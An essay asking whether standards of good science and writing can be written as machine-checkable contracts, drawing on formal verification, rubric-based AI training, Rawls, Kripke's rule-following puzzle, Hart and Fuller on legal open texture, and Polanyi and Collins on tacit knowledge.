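# Can standards of good science and good writing be written as a contract that a machine can check?

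## What the question asks

In programming, a contract is a specification, written in advance, of which pieces of work are acceptable. For some work, the contract is complete enough that a machine can do all the checking. But people judge scientific papers and essays by reading and arguing about them, using standards that they revise over the years. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and people who study science have all asked, in different terms, whether a fixed contract could replace such judgments, and companies that train AI systems now have a practical reason to want an answer.

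Sorting a list of numbers is the textbook example of work with a complete contract. The contract has two clauses: the output is in increasing order, and the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every element occurring as many times as before. In the notation of *Loop invariants* (2012), the clause about order is $a[i] \leq a[i+1]$ for every position $i$ but the last, and the clause about rearrangement is $\mathrm{perm}(a, \mathrm{old}\ a)$, where "old $a$" is the array as it stood before the program ran. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) puts both into one line of Rocq, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks:

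$$\forall l,\ \mathrm{permutation}\,(f\,l)\,l \ \land\ \mathrm{IsSorted}\,(f\,l)$$

Here $f$ is the program and $l$ is any list of natural numbers. The clause about rearrangement rules out a program that always returns the empty list, and the clause about order rules out one that returns its input unchanged. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) includes a proof that the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input. Two sorted rearrangements of the same list must both start with its smallest element, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining elements, down to the empty list.

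A referee judging whether a paper is good science has no such contract. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers to grade two papers written by AI agents as they would grade conference submissions, with marks for quality, clarity, significance and originality. One paper got three out of four for originality, one out of four for clarity and two out of six overall. The form only loosely resembles a contract with four clauses, because it doesn't define how much interest makes a paper significant or whose interest counts. The overall mark is also a further judgement, not a sum of the other marks.

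### Two ways for a machine to check

A checker is a procedure that a machine runs on a piece of work to return pass, fail or a score. A formal checker is either a deterministic program, such as a test suite for code, or a proof kernel, the small core of a system like Rocq that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic. A learned judge is a model trained to match examples of human verdicts. Its standard is contained in its parameters, and nobody needs to have stated the criteria.

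A rubric is somewhere between the two. It is a list of criteria in ordinary language, which a person or a model applies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics are usually used in AI training. The rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria, a language model assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into a single number. The criteria are written down, but what counts as meeting a criterion like "the argument is easy to follow" still depends on the model.

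"Machine-checkable" can mean checkable by a formal checker or by a learned judge. The difference matters a great deal because several familiar arguments refute only the claim about formal checkers. For example, if nobody can put into words what makes an essay good, nobody can write the formal contract, and the rubric will be incomplete too. But a learned judge can be trained on examples without a written definition.

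A model trained to judge papers counts as a contract here, because once training stops, its parameters fix its output for every possible input in advance. Excluding such models by definition would make the question too easy. Nobody can read several billion parameters, though, and for some purposes that is a serious defect, for instance when an author wants to know why a journal rejected her paper.

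A contract is frozen if its criteria do not change after it is written. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses "contract" and "frozen" in this way. An author writes a contract in which each group of requirements has a runnable check, a reviewer goes over it, and the contract is then frozen before anyone drafts the requests that coding agents will receive. In *Freezing the future and scaling the past*, Hildebrandt points out that the code in automated regulation likewise fixes in advance the probability at which the system will act against somebody. Criteria are renegotiated when the people who use them revise them in response to new cases and arguments.

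Contracts can also be mixed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for agreements between AI agents, relies on formal proof for whatever the parties can specify and hands the rest, such as whether a hotel suits a client's description, to experts whom the parties have tried out on borderline cases. It also suggests a limit on how often a party may go back and ask for a more favourable verdict. (Whether a contract means what its writer intended is a separate matter, since a program can satisfy to the letter a contract with a wrong index in it, as an example in *claimcheck* (2026) shows.)

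### Verdicts that depend on how people reached them

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, compares three procedures in a way that helps to say what might be special about science and writing. When several people share a cake and the one who cuts it takes the last piece, the standard of fairness, equal slices, is independent of the procedure, and the procedure reliably meets it. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, whether the defendant committed the offence, but no set of rules gets every case right. Gambling has no independent standard. After a series of fair bets, any distribution of cash is fair because fair bets led to it. The entry *Procedural justice* (2014) in the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* makes the same point with a lottery, in which no ticket holder deserves to win and the winner's claim to the prize comes entirely from the fairness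 of the draw.

Rawls adds that in the gambling case someone has to actually carry out the procedure. A distribution is not fair just because fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

A domain is process-bound when the standing of a verdict depends at least partly on how people reached it. A lottery is entirely process-bound because the draw makes the result correct. A trial is process-bound in a weaker way, because the process only gives force to a verdict that something else makes correct. The jury's deliberations do not affect whether the defendant committed the crime, but they do affect whether the state may lock him up, and a court will set aside a conviction by a bribed jury even if the man is guilty. It is easy to mistake the weaker role of process for the stronger one.

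Peer review is certainly process-bound in the weaker sense. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, treats a compromised review process as a ground for retraction. Its revised guidelines list fake reviewers, citation manipulation and the use of paper mills, which are businesses that produce fraudulent papers to order, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Journals act on such grounds. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* also reports that a Sage journal withdrew more than 40 papers over concerns that included how the journal had reviewed them. Appeals also examine the process, and Willmott (2026), in *Safeguarding science*, describes complaints procedures as a way to examine whether a journal evaluated a manuscript adequately.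 In philosophy, according to Katzav and Vaesen (2017) in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, peer review is the main way journals decide what enters the official record.

None of this shows that review makes a paper good in the way that a draw makes a ticket the winner. COPE recommends that editors offer a fresh review to authors who had no part in a fraud but whose papers a mass retraction would include. That looks very much like a retrial, which makes sense because a court's verdict can be right or wrong. Lee and Schunn go further in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*. They propose treating referees' evaluations as hypotheses based on data, and hypotheses can be false. The trial seems the better model for whether a paper's data support its conclusion, but less obviously so for significance. Whether a problem is worth a field's attention may be partly a matter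 of what the field decides to attend to after arguing about it.

Literary judgement is harder to classify. A prize is like a lottery in that the book the jury picks wins, whatever its merits. Yet critics regularly complain that the jury picked the wrong book, which would make no sense if the jury's choice were what made a book the best. They talk as though there were some further standard. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that standard is anything more than a longer process, in which more readers judge the book over decades.

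### Four things that "compressed into a contract" can mean

Suppose someone announces that she has compressed the standards of a good journal into a contract. She could be making any of four claims.

The most modest claim is that the contract fits the verdicts the journal has already given. A list of every past submission with its verdict would fit perfectly, so a fit is interesting only when the contract is short. There are $2^n$ patterns of acceptance and rejection over $n$ papers, but any given programming language has fewer than $2^{k+1}$ contracts of at most $k$ bits, so contracts of that length can fit less than a fraction $2^{k+1-n}$ of the patterns. A 500-bit contract that fits 1,000 decisions has therefore captured some regularity in them, but that regularity could be anything, including the fame of the authors' universities.

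She may make the more ambitious claim that the contract predicts future verdicts. Disagreement among human reviewers limits how accurate such predictions can be. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Any contract must contradict one committee on each disputed paper, so averaged over the two it will miss at least an eighth of the verdicts. Within that limit, a fair amount of prediction may still be possible. The agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues had graded sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. This is thin evidence, because there were only two papers and both were poor, but it suggests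 that a model can anticipate a rejection without anyone having written down what a good paper is.

A contract that explains does something else: it states what makes the right verdicts right. A rule based on the authors' universities might predict quite well and explain nothing. Nor would an explaining contract fit the record perfectly, because some of the verdicts in the record are mistakes. (For this reason the claims rise in ambition without each one strictly containing the last.)

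Finally, she may claim that the contract can replace the referees, so that its output is the verdict. Rawls's remark about carrying the procedure out applies here. Someone who could predict a lottery draw perfectly could name the winner the day before, but nobody would have won until the draw took place. If scientific or literary standing is like that, even flawless prediction does not justify replacing the referees. If it is more like guilt, there is a strong case for letting a sufficiently accurate contract take their place, and anyone who wants to keep them has to give reasons other than accuracy.

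People often mistake one claim for another. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) expects that documents will come with checklists filled in by language models, with lines such as "Central idea is novel" and "The writing is readable". He says such a list would make him more likely to read a blog post. This is a claim about prediction, because the checklist helps him decide what to read, but he may still think the post is bad after reading it.

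### The renegotiation argument

The main argument against any such contract starts from the fact that standards change. It has four premises.

1. A frozen contract settles every case by criteria fixed when it was written.
2. New work sometimes leads a community to change its criteria, and rightly.
3. The old criteria do not determine the change.
4. No further fixed rule determines it either.

Therefore every frozen contract will in time give verdicts that the community rightly rejects.

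Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it covers learned judges as well as written rules. Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "rightly", because communities also change their criteria out of fashion or fatigue, and individual judges shift theirs merely by judging one piece of work after another, which researchers call criteria drift. If criteria changed only in these ways, a frozen contract would be the more reliable guide, and a community that rejected the contract's verdicts would be mistaken.

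COPE's guidelines give a small example of how premise 3 can be disputed. The revised version lists undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation that warrants retraction. This could be a new criterion that journals needed once capable language models arrived, or an old one, that authors must not deceive their readers, applied to a kind of deception that hardly existed when COPE issued the previous version in 2019. If it is the old one, the existing criteria determined the outcome and nobody renegotiated anything. A defender of contracts will try to redescribe every supposed change of standards this way, and one of the cruxes is how far that redescription can go.

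Revision alone doesn't set science and writing apart from engineering. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, observes that formal specifications often evolve as engineers discover things while building to an informal one, and that a typical processor project has, anecdotally, about three times as many people specifying and validating as designing. But a hardware team eventually settles on a version and ships the chip. The conclusion of the renegotiation argument holds "in time" only if science and writing never reach a final version, and the premises as they stand assume this more than they establish it.

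Premise 4 is that no rule determines how the criteria change. Without this premise, one could reply that a larger contract, containing both the criteria and the rule for revising them, would stay correct. Taken literally, the premise is false, because the verdicts that a community will rightly reach over the next century form a finite list, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The premise has to mean something narrower, and there are two candidates.

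It could mean that nobody is in a position to write or train the right program beforehand. That is a claim about foresight. It may well be true today, and better models could weaken it. Or it could mean that before people have worked through the new case there is no fact about which change is right, just as there is no fact, before the draw, about who deserves the lottery prize. A program that happened to print the right list would then be lucky and not correct, and better models would make no difference. The argument is much stronger on this reading, but it then needs science and writing to be process-bound in the way a lottery is, and the evidence from peer review reaches only as far as the trial. (A contract with the single clause "accept whatever the referees of the day accept" would escape the argument, but a machine can't run it without the referees.)

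Even if all four premises hold, the argument counts mainly against the claims about explaining and replacing. It doesn't affect the claim about fitting past verdicts. It implies that a contract's predictions will eventually go wrong, but not how often. A contract that went wrong on one paper in a thousand after twenty years would be consistent with the conclusion, and NeurIPS committees contradict each other far more often than that.

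### Why the question is now practical

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores each one, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The loop can run millions of times without a person, as long as there is a checker. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule of thumb in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees what good solutions are, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the scores can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

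The record so far fits this fairly well. In mathematics, where a formal checker can settle whether a proof is valid, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) notes that betting markets had put the event in 2035. Work without a checker has moved more slowly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that call for judgement to the tests run by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, that same month. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations clearly useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and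 $3,000 of model usage for each research question. They did all the engineering unaided, but the graders rejected both papers. The graders knew that the papers came from AI agents, and two papers are not many, although a second model failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, but all three writers also worked on the Kirgis study, so this is not separate evidence.

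AI developers have responded by trying to build checkers where none exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how they extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions by having a model grade answers against a rubric and training on the grades. Some also use rubrics in mathematics, to penalise spurious reasoning that checking only the answer would miss. Developers who train a model to write essays this way assume that the rubric, or the learned judge that applies it, is a good enough contract for essays.

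The bet is riskier than a good record of prediction would suggest. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that has tracked some quality tends to stop tracking it once people or training procedures optimize for the measure. The measure can usually be raised without raising the quality, and sustained optimization finds ways to do so.

In a toy model from Cunningham, a reader cares about the quality $q$ of a piece of writing but observes only $s = q + p$, where $p$ is polish. As long as good writers also tend to polish, $s$ is a reliable guide to $q$. Once language models make polish easy to add, he argues, $s$ becomes less reliable. (The harm comes from polish that varies independently of quality. If everybody added the same amount, a reader could subtract it.) A contract that predicts verdicts on papers written without knowledge of it may therefore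 fail on papers written to satisfy it. Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, regards formal proof as the exception, a test that nobody can pass dishonestly as long as its assumptions hold.

Work can be hard to verify because checking it takes a lot of time or labour, or because there is no agreed standard to check it against. People often treat these as the same problem. Wei gives the example of a novel diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test, though it is fairly clear how to test whether it benefits people. Cunningham's list of things that take a lot of work to verify includes both the soundness of a human-written proof and the quality of an academic paper. With enough labour, someone can check the proof by translating it into a formal language and running the kernel. But if the referees disagree about what quality is, no amount of labour will settle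 whether the paper is good.

A rough test is to ask whether the judges would still disagree if they had unlimited time and money and knew every relevant fact. The renegotiation argument concerns only the disagreements that would remain. This test can be hard to apply to research taste, the ability to pick problems worth working on. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common view that even peer review often cannot tell how much an idea will matter and that only time and real-world impact can show it, which suggests that research taste is just slow to check. But even after thirty years, with all the citations counted, two historians can still disagree about whether a much-cited idea advanced its field or led it astray.

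## Why a written rule does not settle every new case

Premises 3 and 4 of the renegotiation argument hold that neither a community's old criteria nor any further rule determines how its criteria should change. Some philosophers have argued that no rule determines its own application. If they are right, both premises follow without evidence from journals or literary prizes. But the same reasoning applies to addition, which machines do very well, so it is probably too general to show that machines can't check standards of science or writing.

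### Plus and quus

The problem comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to write out number series on command and has passed tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". None of his exercises contradicts that reading, because they all stopped at 1000.

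Saul Kripke made the puzzle sharper in a book of 1982, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his version step by step. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by "+" is a different function, called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

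All her past answers fit plus and quus equally well. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of the two numbers, and he doesn't question her memory. He asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant the sum, and how that fact shows that 125 is the answer she ought to give.

More past answers would not help her, because there is a function like quus for every threshold, not only 57. Her answer of 125 eliminates the thresholds from 57 to 68 but leaves all those from 69 upwards, so any finite record of sums fits infinitely many functions. Ordinary words have the same problem. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is. A journal's past decisions fit both "sound and original" and "sound and original until the end of this year,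 and under ten pages after that".

The woman could reply that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes. They also describe what she would do, whereas the sceptic asked what she should do. Verheggen thinks the issues are as unresolved as they were when Kripke raised them. One reply she summarises, by James Shaw, is that the woman meant addition because it is the most regular continuation of her good answers. If this works, it gives arithmetic an advantage, because plus is far more regular than any of its rivals. A hundred decisions by a literary jury may have many continuations that are about equally regular, and critics could disagree about which is most regular.

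### Adding a rule to interpret the rule

Writing a more explicit rule does not solve the problem, because the new rule's words can be reinterpreted too. The woman could explain that to add two numbers she counts out one heap of marbles, then another, and then counts both heaps together. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. A third rule explaining "count" would be open to the same reply. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they do, which is all they can point to once they run out of justifications.

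Lewis Carroll described a similar regress for logical inference in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept the conclusion, (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write C down as a further premise, and then asks why anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. Answering that requires another premise, D, and then another, E. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

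The usual moral is that a rule of inference is useful only if somebody infers with it, and that adding it to the premises achieves nothing. Proof kernels accordingly implement their rules of inference as operations that the program performs on formulas. If a programmer replaced these operations with more axioms, the kernel could never derive anything beyond its axioms.

Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who drew a much broader lesson from the dialogue: no set of explicit precepts can sum up a form of human activity. This sounds much like premise 4, but a machine is not just a list of precepts. A proof kernel checks proofs even though its axioms don't sum up what it does.

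### Calculators work

The regress doesn't depend on any feature of essays or experiments, so if it shows that rules don't settle new cases, the same is true of the rules for addition and the contract for sorting a list. A sceptic could read "≤" in that contract as a relation that reverses for numbers larger than any the programmer has tested. Yet calculators give 125 for 68 + 57, and the sorting contract is about as complete as a contract can be. The regress therefore can't be the reason there is no such contract for essays.

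A calculator does not answer the sceptic. Wittgenstein distinguishes an actual machine, whose parts may bend or melt, from a machine used as a symbol for a way of moving, whose future movements all seem fixed from the start. If an actual calculator shows 5, whether it is broken or is correctly computing quus depends on what its makers wanted. For example, a circuit that stores its results in eight bits adds 200 and 100 and gets 44, because it keeps only the remainder after division by 256. It agrees with addition for every sum up to 255, much as quus does for small numbers. The physics is the same whatever the engineer wanted, but the circuit is faulty if she wanted ordinary addition and works correctly if she wanted addition modulo 256.

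But this rather supports the objection, because engineers built reliable adding machines without refuting the sceptic. They only needed people to agree about which outputs were wrong.

Wittgenstein points to agreement between people. Training brings people to take the same step at the same point when they hear "add 3", and he says that for people trained this way, the order completely determines every step. Mathematicians do not fight over whether somebody has obeyed a rule. Wittgenstein thinks people who share a language must agree in many of their judgements as well as their definitions, just as measuring would not be measuring unless the results were fairly constant. Kripke builds on these remarks in his "sceptical solution". He concedes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, but holds that other people may still say she does if her answers agree with theirs often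 enough.

On this view, arithmetic differs from literary judgement in how far trained people agree about the next case. The difference is one of degree, and researchers can measure it. Two accountants adding up the same column will rarely disagree, and when they do, one of them soon finds a mistake and withdraws his answer. Being able to settle disagreements this way matters as much as the initial agreement. The NeurIPS committees often reached different decisions on the same papers, and a referee who reads a colleague's opposing report often finds no mistake in his own.

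Agreement is only a limited answer to the sceptic. Wright (1984) holds that it supports only a "thinner" notion of correct usage, and that a community is ultimately no better off than a lone speaker when it comes to objective meaning. If everybody drifted into quaddition together, nobody would be left to object. We also need to explain why trained people agree so much more about sums than about papers. Part of the reason must be that no new kind of sum ever turns up.

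### Facts nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the way even a precise word can leave unclear whether it applies to a case nobody foresaw. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991) collects his examples, including a substance that reacts chemically like gold but emits a new kind of radiation, and a table that everyone can see but nobody can grasp. Jewellers use the word "gold" without trouble because they have only needed to distinguish gold from materials they know, such as silver and platinum. A chemist could amend the definition to deal with the radiation, but Waismann thought that such refinement would go on "without ever reaching a final stage".

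The contract for sorting avoids this because it covers only lists of natural numbers, and even a list longer than any seen before is still a list of natural numbers. Mathematicians do sometimes introduce new kinds of objects, such as complex numbers. These have no natural order from smallest to largest, so somebody would have to decide what "sorted" meant for a list of them. A programming language can reject such a list as the wrong type of input, but a journal cannot sensibly reject every new kind of paper, because some of those are the papers its editors most want.

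*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The meaning of "gold" may leave undecided whether the radioactive substance is gold, or it may decide this in a way that nobody has yet worked out. Premise 4 can likewise mean that there is no fact beforehand about how a rule applies to a new case, or only that nobody foresees how it applies. Examples of surprise fit both readings.

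The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly excludes cars, but what about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes? He argues that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate, and that around the core there is a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can't deduce the answer to a debatable case from the rule. Further rules about how to interpret rules reduce the uncertainty without removing it, as Hart explains in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), because they too contain general words that need interpreting. (This is the regress again, but in a form that troubles actual courts.)

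Hart argues that lawmakers cannot settle everything in advance because they don't know what combinations of facts will arise, and their own aims are therefore partly indeterminate. He imagines that an electric toy car turns up in the park. When the lawmakers banned vehicles, they chose peace and quiet over ordinary motor traffic, but they never decided whether peace and quiet should also outweigh children's pleasure in toy cars. Whoever decides the case makes the rule's aim more definite.

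This supports the stronger reading of premise 4 better than anything in Waismann or Kripke does, because it gives a reason to think that the answer didn't exist beforehand. It isn't conclusive, since there may be a fact about what the lawmakers would have chosen if asked about toy cars, and a good enough model of them might predict it. But Kripke's objection to dispositions applies here too, because what they would have chosen is not necessarily what they should have chosen.

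Hart accepts that officials can make a rule about vehicles decide the case of a toy car. They can freeze the meaning of "vehicle" by picking some features of the plain case and treating them as necessary and sufficient, whatever the consequences. They gain predictability, but they settle future questions "in the dark". Bix therefore reads Hart's argument as being about good policy more than about the nature of language. In Hart's view, all legal systems compromise between certainty and leaving questions open, and the right compromise depends on the field. Economists treat the choice as a question of relative costs. A fixed rule against killing works because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and lawmakers can list most of them. Nobody could write such a rule for taking due care, because the situations that require care vary too much. Science seems to have standards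 of both kinds. The ban on inventing data resembles the rule against killing, and the requirement for adequate controls resembles the duty of care.

### The truck on the pedestal

Hart's account suggests that a contract might work in core cases and fail only in borderline ones. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denies that rules are reliable even in core cases. He asks whether the ban on vehicles would exclude a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller thinks easy cases are easy only because everyone can see what the rule is for, so nobody has to worry about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac.

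He also imagines a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning the police arrest a passenger who has nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and releases the first has been unfaithful to the law. A machine that detected sleep perfectly would fine the first and release the second, and neither is a borderline case of sleep.

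Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that Fuller's examples undermine Fuller's own theory of meaning. The memorial raises a problem under the rule against vehicles only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Schauer concludes that words have a meaning apart from the rule's purpose, and that following that meaning sometimes leads to a bad result. His real example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a man who killed his grandfather and stood to inherit under his grandfather's will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

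Schauer also points out that meanings can change over the years and still be fixed at any one time. The two American baseball leagues used to have different strike zones under the same rule book, but an umpire in one league was not free to use the other league's zone. This partly supports the case for frozen contracts, since a contract that matches current practice may keep matching it for quite a while. It does not resolve cases like *Riggs*, where the meaning of the statute had not changed but the judges could not accept the result.

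One could try to write the purpose into the rule by banning only vehicles that make the park noisy or unsafe. That would admit the truck, but it would also admit a silent electric car driven at walking pace, and later perhaps fifty such cars every Sunday.

### Every study must have a control group

A journal might adopt the rule that every study must have a control group. The rule fits an ordinary drug trial well, where investigators give the drug to a hundred patients picked at random and a placebo to another hundred. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in their outcomes is evidence of the drug's effect. To make the rule checkable, the journal uses this case to define a control group as a set of participants whom the investigators assigned to go without the treatment.

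This definition excludes natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who receives the treatment. In London in the 1850s, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets. One drew its water from a stretch of the Thames polluted by sewage, and the other from further upstream. The physician John Snow compared deaths from cholera among their customers. He had not assigned the households to either company, so the journal would have to reject his study, one of the most admired in epidemiology. The journal therefore amends the rule to require a comparison group that did not receive the treatment, however the groups were formed.

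The amended rule allows a study that compares people who choose to take vitamins with people who don't. The first group may also smoke less and exercise more, and the vitamins may have nothing to do with their better health. So the journal adds that the groups must not differ systematically in anything else that affects the outcome. Snow's study still roughly meets the rule, because the two companies' customers lived side by side.

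In February 1987 astronomers saw a star explode in a nearby galaxy. Underground detectors had picked up about two dozen neutrinos a few hours before the light arrived. The rule excludes this observation because there was one star and no comparison group. The journal exempts studies that make no claim about causes, but the exemption doesn't apply here because physicists claimed that the collapse of the star's core had produced the neutrinos. Much of the observation's value lay in that claim. They could support it because the detectors normally recorded so few events that a burst within seconds stood out.

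The journal amends the rule again. A claim about causes must now rest on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the comparison may be with the same thing at other times. The supernova claim passes, but so does a school's claim that a new textbook worked because its pupils read better in June than in September, although children generally read better after a year at school. Finally, the journal requires authors to rule out other reasonable explanations. This gives the right answer in every case so far, but only because the rule has become a duty of care, and referees must again decide what is reasonable.

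In each of these cases the rule's wording fails, but it is much less clear that any of them changed the standard behind it. No astronomer in 1987 thought the observation was defective because it lacked a second star. Researchers would have agreed about each case before the journal worded a rule for it, and many could have explained that the point of controls is to rule out rival explanations. A defender of contracts can therefore say that this purpose determined all the answers from the start and the journal drafted its rule badly. On that account, the example supports premise 3 only for criteria as people write them down. It gives little support to premise 4, because if trained people agree about a case they have never met, their judgement follows a pattern that a learned judge might pick up from examples.

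### When the aim is unsettled too

A closer parallel to Hart's toy car would be a drug for a fatal disease that only twenty people in the world have. All earlier patients died within a year. A randomised trial would leave ten people untreated. If the investigators treat all twenty and compare them with the earlier patients, nobody goes without the drug, but the evidence may be weaker. Two referees could agree on every fact, including how much weaker it is, and still disagree about whether the second design is good enough. People came to require control groups in cases where they could reach certainty with less harm, and they may never have had to weigh that requirement against ten lives. Wording the rule better won't settle the disagreement, and there may be no shared pattern of judgement for a model to learn.

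No general argument about rules can establish how often such cases come up. If they make up 4% of submissions, and a frozen contract is right about all the others but no better than a coin toss on these, it will conflict with the community's later decisions on only 2% of papers. The share will not stay at 4%, though. Bix notes that on Hart's account people slowly reach a consensus about old borderline cases while new ones arise. A frozen contract does not incorporate the consensus on the old cases, so its errors accumulate as new ones come in.

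On the stronger reading of premise 4, nothing settles a case before somebody decides it, so a contract's decision is not a mistake when it is made. Hart says it doesn't matter which side of the road the rule prescribes, so long as there is a rule. A coin could have chosen the side. Anyone who objects to a machine making the choice about the twenty patients therefore has to explain why people should make it themselves, by weighing the reasons on each side. Hart says that someone must "take the responsibility" for such decisions. He may well be right, but this does not follow from the rule having left the case open.

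## Judgement that people share but cannot put into words

The journal that wanted a rule about control groups kept failing to write down a standard its referees already shared. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought skilled judgement was usually like this. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Polanyi knows how to ride a bicycle, for instance, but can't say how he keeps his balance.

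He explains this by how attention works. People can describe what they are attending to, Polanyi holds, but they are unsure or ignorant of whatever they merely rely on while attending to something else. Someone following the argument of an essay relies on its rhythm and the order of its sentences. She can stop and study one word, and then she can describe it, but while she does so the word no longer contributes to the argument. She may therefore know that a paragraph is bad and still blame the wrong part of it. (The philosopher Frank Sibley held, similarly, that no list of plain features entitles anyone to call a poem graceful.)

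If Polanyi is right, referees who list their criteria will produce an incomplete rubric, however honest and patient they are. Someone else might still be able to fill in the rest, just as engineers have built riderless bicycles that balance, using equations most cyclists have never seen.

### Secrets, bodies and societies

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, thinks Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he says people have confused them because they usually occur together and feel the same to anyone trying to acquire them.

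Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise that the other person needs to hear it. Collins's first paper (1974) was about physicists learning to build a new kind of laser. None of them got one working from written sources alone, and much of what they were missing was relational knowledge. Such knowledge delays a written rubric but doesn't prevent one, because someone can ask for it. *Troubling the Tacit* (2022), a review essay on Collins's work, discusses an interview procedure that researchers use to explore what writers in ordinary workplaces know tacitly. Some answers would be easy to program into a formal checker, such as "discard readings taken before the repair", but others would not, such as "be wary of that group's results". A learned judge may not need the interview. If referees keep rejecting papers that rely on a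 faulty instrument, a model trained on their verdicts could pick up the pattern.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins believes that people could make it explicit in principle. It probably matters more for running an experiment than for judging the paper about it, although an editor who reads a sentence aloud and feels that it is awkward may be using something similar. A rubric can list that awkwardness as a fault without identifying its cause. Somatic tacit knowledge doesn't rule out a formal checker, since an instrument can measure what a body responds to. It doesn't rule out a learned judge either, since people can report what they felt.

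Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by taking part. Chicago Reference, describing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), gives the rules of language as an example. It classes balancing on a bicycle as somatic, but riding through traffic as partly collective. Collins says a machine can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. A contract for bread would have to contain that judgement. Collins thinks people cannot make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might explain social life well enough to do it.

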